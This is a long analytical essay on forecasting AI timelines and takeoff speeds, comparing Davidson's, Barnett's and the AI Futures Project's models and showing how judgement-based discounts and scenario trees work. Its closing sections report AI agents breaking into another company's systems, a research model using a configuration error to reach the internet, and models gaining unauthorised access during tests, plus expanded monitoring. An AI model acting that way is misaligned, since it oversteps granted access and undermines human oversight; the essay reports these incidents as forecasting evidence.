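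Treating AI as an exception is easier to justify than treating a railway as one, because AI differs in a specific way and economists have a theory of why the difference matters. The usual objection is that every planner thinks the current project is special, and that past overruns came from planners who thought so. But AI's novelty also makes the model less reliable. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that predicting explosive growth means using growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. If AI really is unlike anything before it, past technologies should get less weight. Some of the weight they lose should go to the model, and some to a wide distribution that includes outcomes both faster and slower than the model predicts.

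Novelty is also less of a problem for the parts of a takeoff than for the whole. Companies have built hundreds of chip factories, and governments have tried many times to restrict valuable technologies. A forecaster can use those records to set the length of each delay and leave the mixing until the end. There is no comparable record of research with a fixed stock of chips and a growing population of AI researchers, so a forecaster has to rely on the model's estimate or on judgement for r, the returns to software research.

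## Adjusting by judgement: Davidson and Barnett

A forecaster who has corrected a model for every friction with a usable estimate may still believe that its results are wrong. The simplest remedy is to adjust the results by judgement and publish both the original and adjusted versions. Davidson and Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, did this in 2023 in enough detail for others to check the arithmetic. Davidson adjusted the length of takeoff, and Barnett adjusted the date when transformative AI would arrive. Better evidence has since replaced some of the inputs to their forecasts.

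### Davidson's model and Davidson's beliefs

Open Philanthropy published the Monte Carlo results of the Full Takeoff Model and, in a separate table, Davidson's own beliefs. All the figures give the length of takeoff in years, from his 20% milestone to his 100% milestone.

| Percentile | General economy: model | General economy: Davidson | AI research: model | AI research: Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
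| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

The research columns cover tasks in software and hardware research. Takeoff is longer there because research may be easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it may already do most research tasks, so takeoff in research is measured from an earlier date.

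Davidson made two changes by judgement. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to allow for lags and for chores such as gathering data.

The changes nearly cancel at the median. The 30% increase alone would raise it from 2.9 years to 3.8, and the extra fast takeoffs bring it back to about 3. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reported a prediction of about three years, which matches both the model's median and Davidson's own. The tails moved much more. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives the model about a 15% chance of a takeoff under one year and a 14% chance of one over ten years. Davidson's figures are about 25% and 20%, so the chance of a takeoff outside the range of one to ten years rises from roughly 30%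 to 45%.

### Rebuilding the table from the stated rule

Davidson's two changes are specific enough to test. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a jump that makes takeoff shorter than a year, and otherwise takeoff follows the model's distribution with every duration multiplied by 1.3. If F is the model's cumulative distribution, the chance that takeoff lasts less than T years (for T of at least one) is

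0.1 + 0.9 × F(T/1.3)

Setting this to 0.5 gives F = 0.4/0.9, or 44%. The model's 44th percentile is about 2.5 years, and 1.3 times that is 3.2 years. The same steps give the other percentiles.

| Percentile | General economy: rule | General economy: Davidson | AI research: rule | AI research: Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 3.2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 80th | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
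| 90th | 15 | 20 | 18 | 25 |

For research tasks, the rule closely matches Davidson's table up to the 80th percentile, then falls seven years short. For the general economy, it is slightly too slow at the fast end and five years short at the 90th percentile. Matching Davidson's figures for the economy would require a stretch of about 1.2 at the median, 1.4 at the 80th percentile and 1.7 at the 90th.

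His "10% more" might instead mean ten points above the model's original 15%. Stretching every run pushes some of the fast ones past a year, which cuts that 15% to about 9%. Reaching 25% would then take about 18 points of jumps. The 50th, 80th and 90th percentiles would be about 2.8, 8 and 14 years, so the fit at the slow end would be even worse.

Davidson may have believed that frictions lengthen slow takeoffs proportionally more than fast ones, or he may just have preferred round numbers. He gives no reason, so nobody can apply his judgement to a new run of the model. Someone who updated the inputs and applied the published rule would give slow takeoffs less probability than Davidson probably would have. The difference is modest, though. His table implies about a 14% chance of an economy-wide takeoff longer than 15 years, and the rule gives 10%. He called his probabilities "massively in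 flux", and he probably couldn't have told those two figures apart by eye.

Stating the changes separately was still useful, because a reader can accept one and reject the other. A reader who thinks sudden jumps are very unlikely can keep only the 30% change, which gives 1.0, 3.8 and 16 years for the economy at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

Neither table includes a deliberate slowdown, though Davidson's own figures already include ordinary testing and gradual release. A forecaster who expects a deliberate slowdown should add the full delay it would cause, but should not add more time for routine safety testing.

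The assumed amount of compute needed to train fully general AI affected the results more than either judgement did. Open Philanthropy also reported a run in which the median requirement was about 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, instead of 10^36. The median takeoff in the general economy fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile from 12.5 to 6.1. The chance of a takeoff in under one year roughly doubled, to about 31%. Davidson said that on this assumption his own figure would be about 40%, again about ten points above the model's.

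### Barnett's corrections in both directions

Barnett's forecast started from an estimate of the compute sufficient to train transformative AI, which he treated as a lower bar than automating every cognitive task. He regarded the estimate as an upper bound because developers might find a way that needed less compute. This made the model that turned the estimate into dates too slow in one respect. But the model also ignored delays from outside AI development, such as regulation and war, and the chance that the whole approach was mistaken.

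He corrected the first problem at the input, by lowering the compute requirement by a few orders of magnitude. His own distribution was centred on about 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He corrected the second at the output, by moving the final date back. Correcting an input lets the model calculate the consequences. A lower compute requirement brings early dates forward by a different amount from late ones, and that difference is hard to estimate by eye.

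In defending the forecast, he compared it with the Full Takeoff Model. When he entered 10^33 FLOP, world output in the model began growing by more than 30% a year in about 2032.

| Stage | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model with Barnett's compute figure | 2032 |
| After four years added for robots | 2036 |
| Barnett's forecast if no large delay or disaster occurs | Probably by 2038 |
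| Barnett's median after delays and model uncertainty | 2043 to 2053 |

The last step, which accounts for regulation, war and model error, is the largest and the least explained. It adds roughly 5 to 15 years, and Barnett did not say how much each factor contributes.

The four years for robots may also be partly double counted. Davidson's model assigns a fixed share of tasks to physical capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's draft, describes this as an indirect way of modelling a shortage of robots. Extra time is needed only for the part of the shortage that goes beyond Davidson's assumption.

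Barnett's first published distribution gave transformative AI only a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. A reader pointed out that the Full Takeoff Model with low training requirements gave a 28% chance of full automation by then, and argued that outside delays could not explain the fourteenfold difference. The reader thought there was at least a 20% chance of no serious delay if AI were advancing that fast. Multiplying 28% by 20% gives a probability of at least 5.6%, even if every serious delay pushes the date past 2030. The reader added that doubt about a model should usually raise a probability as small as 2%, since the model could be wrong in either direction.

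Barnett agreed that 3% to 6% would have been better and changed the figure to 5%, and later to 18%. He said he made the revisions mostly because it was hard to draw the curve he wanted with an online tool, and that his underlying view had changed little. If so, the curve had been a poor record of that view. A forecaster who adjusts by judgement should first write down a few probabilities, such as the chance before 2030, and then check that the published curve agrees with them.

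### Criticisms of the Full Takeoff Model

Adjusting a model's results by 30% makes sense only if the results are already roughly right. The critics of Davidson's model mostly disputed that its results were.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected most strongly to the evidence for the gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation. Davidson had looked partly at how much compute separates weak from strong performance within one field, such as Go. But the gap depends on the difference between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks for AI, which are usually in different fields. Some of the evidence also gives only a minimum. If one piece of evidence puts the gap at two orders of magnitude or more and another puts it at five or more, the estimate should be at least five. Davidson's best guess of four looked to the reviewer like an average. In Davidson's simple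 calculation, each extra order of magnitude adds about two and a half years before AI starts to help.

The same reviewer thought the model left out something that could speed up takeoff. Davidson multiplies software quality by physical compute, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. Experiments comparing two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer behind today's language models, suggest that the factor can grow with scale. A transformer trained with C FLOP performs like an LSTM trained with an amount that grows as C^1.18, which makes the transformer's advantage about tenfold at 10^24 FLOP and about 1,400-fold at 10^36. A forecaster who measured the advantage at the smaller scale and assumed it was constant would underestimate it by a factor of about 150 at the larger one, and three such advances would compound the error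 to a factor of several million. The extrapolation covers twelve orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the direction is clear. The reviewer expected takeoff to come sooner and go faster than in the model if such algorithmic advances arrive, and to go slower if they do not, which widens both tails of the forecast, as Davidson's own adjustment did.

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues only for later dates, citing worsening training data, weak abstract reasoning, slower economic growth, duplicated research, and a possible war over Taiwan, where most leading chips are made. To account for duplicated research, the Full Takeoff Model raises research effort to a power below 1 before adding it to the total. According to the review, lowering that power from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with Davidson's best-guess settings.

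At 0.7, doubling the research effort makes progress about 62% faster, and at 0.1 only 7% faster. The 7% is much less than the 32% that GATE's developers took from computer chess for doubling the number of researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, replied that the same change added only two or three years with faster settings. He also argued that the penalty should not apply when AI makes each existing researcher twice as fast, because no extra people are duplicating one another's work. The five years are therefore closer to an upper limit on this friction's effect than to a central estimate.

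The review calls its five arguments independent, but their delays cannot simply be added together. The review accepts that a breakthrough in abstract reasoning would also reduce the need for data, so one advance could end the delays from both. It also estimates that an invasion of Taiwan would set AI back 20 months, and cites a Metaculus forecast of a 40% chance of one by 2035. That gives an expected delay of eight months, but the actual delay would be either nothing or 20 months, so stretching the timeline uniformly would represent it badly.

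Another critic found that the model's code sets the compute needed to automate 5% or 10% of tasks by extending the gap between 20% and 100% downwards. If a forecaster decides that the last tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% at 10^32 FLOP, the requirement for 5% falls from about 10^30.6 FLOP to 10^29.5. In the model, investors start spending heavily when AI can automate 6% of tasks, so they would start about two and a half years earlier. A forecaster who widened the gap to represent a friction, such as scarce data for the hardest jobs, would unintentionally bring the investment boom forward.

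The critic concluded more broadly that listing a model's biases is premature until someone has shown that its equations resemble the real process. This is a good reason to distrust claims about how the model's parts interact. It is a weaker objection to Davidson's final table, since he could widen a distribution without knowing which equation was wrong. But a 30% correction covers only the omissions he had thought of, and a structural error could be much larger.

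### How the forecasts have fared

No one can score either forecast yet, because the takeoff Davidson described is not complete and Barnett's median is at least 17 years away. The inputs to both forecasts are easier to check.

Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double every 2.5 years before investment picked up. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold yearly growth, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months, or four times as fast. The comparison is imperfect because Davidson's figure was deliberately cautious, but he estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. Compute has also grown faster than he expected. His growth rates for chip spending and chip performance after investment picks up imply that yearly purchases of computing power rise about 1.6-fold a year, while the world's stock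 of AI chips has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

Kokotajlo ran the model in 2023 with a training requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a smaller gap and higher returns to software research. In his run, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress becomes explosive in mid-2028. By Davidson's formula, automating 32% of tasks multiplies research output by 1.5 to 3.2. Technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times to METR, which are near the lower end of that range and would also fit a somewhat smaller share of automated tasks. With Davidson's best-guess settings, even 20% automation of the general economy doesn't arrive until about 2036, and the reported gains look closer to Kokotajlo's run.

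Barnett was too optimistic about training compute. After publishing his forecast, he became more hopeful that a training run of 10^28 FLOP might happen before 2026. The largest run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and at the usual growth of four- to fivefold a year, the largest run a year later would still have been about 40 times too small. Partly because of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, he also became more doubtful that transformative AI would arrive this century.

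## Adjusting by judgement: the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has revised its model and forecasts several times since April 2025, and its members have explained what they later thought was wrong with earlier versions. Their record shows how well a discount for unknown errors held up after they found some of those errors.

Their dates refer to different milestones, so two dates can differ without any change of view.

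| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI that can replace all of an AI project's coders |
| Superhuman coder | With 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each coding 30 times as fast as its best coder |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI that makes every human AI researcher obsolete |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work |
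| Superintelligence | AI as far above the best humans as twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive work |

The superhuman coder comes from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* and is a stricter standard than the automated coder, which the project adopted later.

### The first discount

*AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in 2027, but its authors' median forecasts were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters behind the scenario's timelines model, expected the explosion later still. The model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and his own median was 2030.

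The team said its all-things-considered dates allowed for geopolitics and the wider economy, but gave no breakdown of the adjustment. Lifland later said he had also pushed his forecast back because of unknown unknowns.

### A critic reads the code

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the timelines model. The model started from an AI time horizon of 15 minutes, measured at an 80% success rate, and extended it until it reached the level of a superhuman coder. Each main forecaster gave roughly 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which every doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, n doublings take

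4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 months

Because 0.9^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. One reader tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The table shows how that changes the time needed to reach Lifland's threshold of ten years (20,000 working hours), before counting any help from AI.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
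|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting 60 billion times lower delays the milestone by only eight months on the superexponential curve. The milestone's date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed 4.5 months and 10%, and the original model included no range for the 10%.

The critic also objected to the use of judgement inside the model. For example, the team had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, but still used judgement to forecast when AI would reach the top of the benchmark.

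Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of the arguments for the superexponential curve, and apologised for a widely shared graph that did not show a typical run of the model. He defended using judgement, arguing that a model restricted to well-measured factors would leave out highly relevant ones. He also said that the probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would stay above 10% even without the superexponential curve. In the discussion that followed, he accepted that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

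Lifland was right that leaving out a factor amounts to guessing that its effect is zero. But a discount applied to a model's output is hard to interpret when the model already includes judgements. He had set the threshold at ten years, partly to allow for the limits of METR's tests, while his co-forecaster used about six weeks. If the doubling time is constant, that choice alone adds more than two years to the forecast. If his final discount also allowed for the limits of the tests, he counted the same doubt twice.

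The critique did not cover the all-things-considered forecast, which gave the dates the team believed, because the team had published almost nothing about how it made that forecast. Outsiders could examine only the dates that the model produced.

The critique also concerned how much AI speeds up research before it can replace coders. Lifland had not examined that part closely and said the model's speedup seemed intuitively reasonable. Six months later, the speedup turned out to be the largest source of error the team found.

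### Where three to five years came from

The new model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave December 2031 as the arrival date of the superhuman coder, using Lifland's median parameters. The comparable part of the old model, using that model's median parameters, gave January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on a plain exponential. The new date is therefore about three to five years later. The team broke down the five-year difference.

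| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input to research | About 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mainly for the time horizon | About 1 year |

The two years have two causes. One is that the old model left out diminishing returns. It implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Suppose there are diminishing returns, with r equal to 1, and that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If AI then permanently doubles research effort relative to what it would have been, software growth doubles at first but is only 20% above its old rate after a year and 6% above it after two. Software eventually ends up about seven and a half months ahead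 of where it would have been, whereas under the old model it would gain an extra year's progress every year.

The other cause is the speedup assumed from AI systems that come before the superhuman coder. The old model assumed that AI halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, the halfway system would make it three times as fast. The new model gives much lower speedups for these intermediate systems. The team attributed half of that difference to a bug and half to an optimistic choice of method.

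Lifland's first discount was between one and two years, so it covered perhaps a third of the later correction. In December 2025 he thought his instinct had been right and 2030 looked like a better forecast than December 2028. But other modellers already knew about some of the factors he had allowed for as unknowns. Davidson's 2023 model, for example, included diminishing returns to research. By comparing the model with earlier ones, he could have replaced part of the discount with an explicit correction.

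### Longer timelines and faster takeoff

Lifland applied a new discount to the new model, moving his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. He did this mainly to allow for mistakes and limitations that nobody had noticed, and for a possible shortage of data, since the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

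Measured from the end of 2025, these changes make the wait about a third longer at the median and about 60% longer at the 90th percentile. Davidson also stretched the slow end of his distribution more than the middle. Lifland said the new model needed a smaller discount than the old one because the team had tested it better. The old model's discount had lengthened the wait by 30% to 55%, depending on which part of 2030 he meant, so the reduction was modest at most.

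For takeoff, he moved the other way.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| More than three years | 57% | 40% |

He moved most of the probability he took from slow takeoffs to the range of one to three years, because of what he thought the model omitted. After AI has automated coding, the model's takeoff depends heavily on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of AI's speedup to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, with taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. Five doublings then take 7.4 times as long as the first, compared with 2.8 times in the AI 2027 model. Successive doublings get faster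 in only 38% of the simulations.

In the remaining simulations, superintelligence usually arrives only after more compute becomes available. The model includes a growing supply of chips but leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Lifland thought a year might be long enough for these contributions to matter. They would rarely affect a takeoff of a few months, but they could sustain one that would otherwise stall. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to choose research that needs less compute.

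Lifland still believed that unknown errors would, on average, make takeoff slower than the model predicts, but he raised the probabilities of a fast takeoff because he thought the omitted accelerants were stronger. A reader who doubts that hardware can respond within three years should therefore put the probability of a takeoff under three years somewhat below the model's 43%. These accelerants matter less for the date of the automated coder, since AI can do little to speed up chip production before then.

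Kokotajlo's takeoff adjustment resembled Lifland's, but he handled timelines differently. He kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% probability to a dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and 6% to no artificial general intelligence even by 2050. He extended it toward earlier dates because of his intuition and some private information, and toward later dates out of caution. He did not expect evidence about takeoff to settle much within a year, and he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

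Allowing for unknown errors in a model, without knowing which way they lean, supports Kokotajlo's wider range but not Lifland's later median. Suppose a model predicts a wait of five years, and a forecaster thinks the true wait is as likely to be longer by any given factor as shorter by the same factor. The average wait rises, because doubling five years adds more than halving it removes, but the median stays at five. A later median requires a reason to think that unnoticed errors usually make such models predict too short a wait, and Lifland had one example, his team's previous model.

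The choice of curve could change the forecast more than either adjustment. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, assuming plain exponential growth in the time horizon delayed the forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the forecast back to 2030.

### Three anchors in August 2026

The time horizon was a weak basis for forecasts, partly because nobody knew what horizon would correspond to an automated coder. After publishing *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in April, the team named two other kinds of evidence that could change its forecasts, measurements of how much AI speeds up coding and revenue from AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the team had added both to the model by August. The model now uses time horizons, coding speedup and revenue to make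 three separate estimates of the effective compute that an automated coder requires, and each author decides how to weight them.

The team preferred the coding speedup, or uplift. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The next table changes only the current uplift.

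| Current uplift | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average in an internal survey at Anthropic | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Upper result of a METR study | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | Lower result of the same study | Spring 2030 |

METR considered its results too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The Anthropic employees probably overestimated their gains. Better measurement of present uplift could therefore bring the date forward by about eight months or push it back by almost two years. This range, about two and a half years, is wider than Lifland's entire December 2025 discount.

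All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is a check on only one input, because the three versions share the model's projections of compute and staff and its account of how research responds to them. An error in any of these shared parts would affect all three dates.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
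| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates for the automated coder assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without regulation or voluntary pauses, so anyone who expects either has to add the delay. Lifland's median had moved earlier by about two and a half years since December, even though progress during 2025 was only about 65% of the scenario's pace in the team's first count (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

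The August version also simulates the leading project's training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Forecasters who had been adding a retraining delay to the AI Futures Project's takeoff figures should stop.

### The reversal in November 2026

In November 2026 METR reported on 11 weeks spent studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to derive a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI. That matches 2^0.8, which applies the 80% to the logarithm of the speedup. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range.

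In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The authors now give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

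The team compared several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Research taste extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's measure of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
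| Self-reported uplift extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The team corrects the model with new evidence by discarding every run that disagrees with the observation and forecasting from the rest, which leaves the equations unchanged. But if fewer than 4% of runs reached the observed speed, the remaining runs have unusual parameter values, from the edges of ranges that the team chose largely by judgement. If the model was too slow because its structure is wrong, filtering selects parameters that compensate for the error, and the forecast then relies on them. The forecast also depends on which observations the runs must match. Requiring them to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 as well makes the predicted dates later. The team looked for the reason its model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

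The observation behind the filter is uncertain too. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) People outside the project were surprised too. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

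Others think the revision went too far. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal task horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extended METR trend would predict. This objection applies most directly to the time-horizon anchor. It is weaker against an estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, though METR's estimate is also most reliable for work that is easy to measure.

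### Checking a discount for unknown errors

The errors found in December 2025 had made the project's old model three to five years too fast, while evidence from November 2026 suggests its replacement was too slow. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, Lifland's first discount moved his forecast away from the right answer, because AI 2027's definitions mean the superhuman coder cannot arrive after the researcher. Two revisions are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to use wider ranges, and they do not support the idea that unknown errors always make models too fast.

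Forecasters can collect better evidence by recording the direction and size of each error they find, and whether checking a standard list of frictions would have caught it. They should also keep the old code and run it with the new data, to separate mistakes in the model from changes in the world.

Near-term predictions offer a quicker check. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote down what would change his mind. Growth in AI revenue of fourfold or more in 2026 would shorten his timelines, and twofold or less would lengthen them. If a forecaster also gives a probability to each result, a surprise can change the weight on the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident that the August model was sound, and that a sound model gave 4% to the acceleration METR reported, while an unsound one gave it 20%. If the report is right, confidence in the model falls to

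(0.8 × 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%

The February 2027 date from the filtered runs would then deserve less than half the weight, and the rest would go to forecasts that do not depend on the model's equations.

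## Weighting scenarios and combining models

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, so a forecaster who wants all-things-considered dates cannot keep the AI Futures Project's assumption of no pauses or regulation. A scenario tree splits the future into branches, such as no slowdown, company pauses, government limits and a chip supply shock. The forecaster gives each branch a probability, makes a separate forecast for each, and adds up the weighted results. A forecaster who is unsure which model to believe can use an ensemble, which pools the forecasts of several models of the same future.

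### A tree with three branches

Suppose the question is whether takeoff will last less than three years. The Monte Carlo results for the Full Takeoff Model supply the forecast for a branch with no slowdown. For the other branches, the forecaster adds a delay to every run. If p_i is the probability of branch i, then

P(under three years) = sum over branches of p_i × P(under three years in branch i)

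The probabilities and delays below are invented, and the third column of figures comes from interpolating between the model's published percentiles.

| Branch | Probability | Delay during takeoff | Chance of takeoff in under three years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 60% | None | 51% | 30.6 points |
| Company pauses | 30% | Six months | 44% | 13.2 points |
| Government limits | 10% | Two years | 15% | 1.5 points |
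| All branches | 100% | | | 45% |

The branches must cover every possibility without overlapping. Companies might pause in a future where governments also set limits, so a forecaster can sort futures by the strongest measure taken or add a branch for the combination. A supply shock can be handled the same way. The 2023 review of Davidson's model cited a 40% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2035. If the yearly risk is constant over those 12 years, the chance of an invasion during any three-year takeoff is about 12%.

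Some branches are also more likely when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose that without a halt, takeoff would last either one year or five, with equal probability, and that governments would order a two-year halt in 40% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones. Applying the overall 25% chance of a halt to both cases gives a 37.5% chance that takeoff lasts under two years. The right answer is 30%, because halts are more common in the fast cases.

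### Events and continuous frictions

A scenario tree suits a friction that either happens or doesn't. If a model predicts a one-year takeoff and there is a 20% chance of a three-year halt, the tree gives an 80% chance of one year and a 20% chance of four. Adding the average delay of 0.6 years to the model's figure would instead give 1.6 years, which matches neither outcome.

Monitoring is a continuous friction, so the forecaster needs to know how large it is, not how likely it is to happen. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of what its models do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. This friction is fairly small, since software efficiency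 that triples every year makes up for a 20% overhead in about two months.

Representing a continuous friction with a few branches distorts the forecast. Suppose frictions stretch a takeoff of 2.5 years by a factor between 1 and 1.6, with every value equally likely. Takeoff then has a one in three chance of lasting less than three years. A tree with two equally weighted branches, one at each end of the range, gives a one in two chance and rules out every length between 2.5 and four years. More branches would shrink the error, but it is easier to draw the stretch factor at random in each Monte Carlo run.

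### The pauses of 2026

Five interruptions at the two companies provide some evidence about the company branch. OpenAI's agents carried out the first break-in, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have critical hacking abilities. It paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in late October that training had resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at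 11 days.

Anthropic described its first two interruptions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The second followed incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

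| When | Company | What it stopped | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month | Staff could not check new tasks fast enough |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking abilities |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorised access during tests |
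| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| November to January | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident |

Both companies interrupted their work at least twice within eight months, so a 60% chance of no slowdown during a takeoff looks far too high. Most of the interruptions ended within weeks, once the companies had fixed the problem, but the last one is still going on. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will delay the training run further if its safety and security work is not good enough by January.

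OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a sixth of the time from the start of July to the end of November. At that rate, a three-year takeoff would include about six months of pauses, the figure in the three-branch example. That probably overstates the delay, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its first pause and Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during its current one. But OpenAI did hold back its largest run for more than two weeks.

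The dates come from the companies. Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day training begins. It still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the pauses had little visible effect on its products.

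Moving the whole 60% from "no slowdown" to "company pauses" lowers the chance of a takeoff in under three years from 45% to 41%. Moving a further 20 points from company pauses to government limits lowers it to 35%. A moderate change in the chance of government limits could therefore matter more than making company pauses almost certain.

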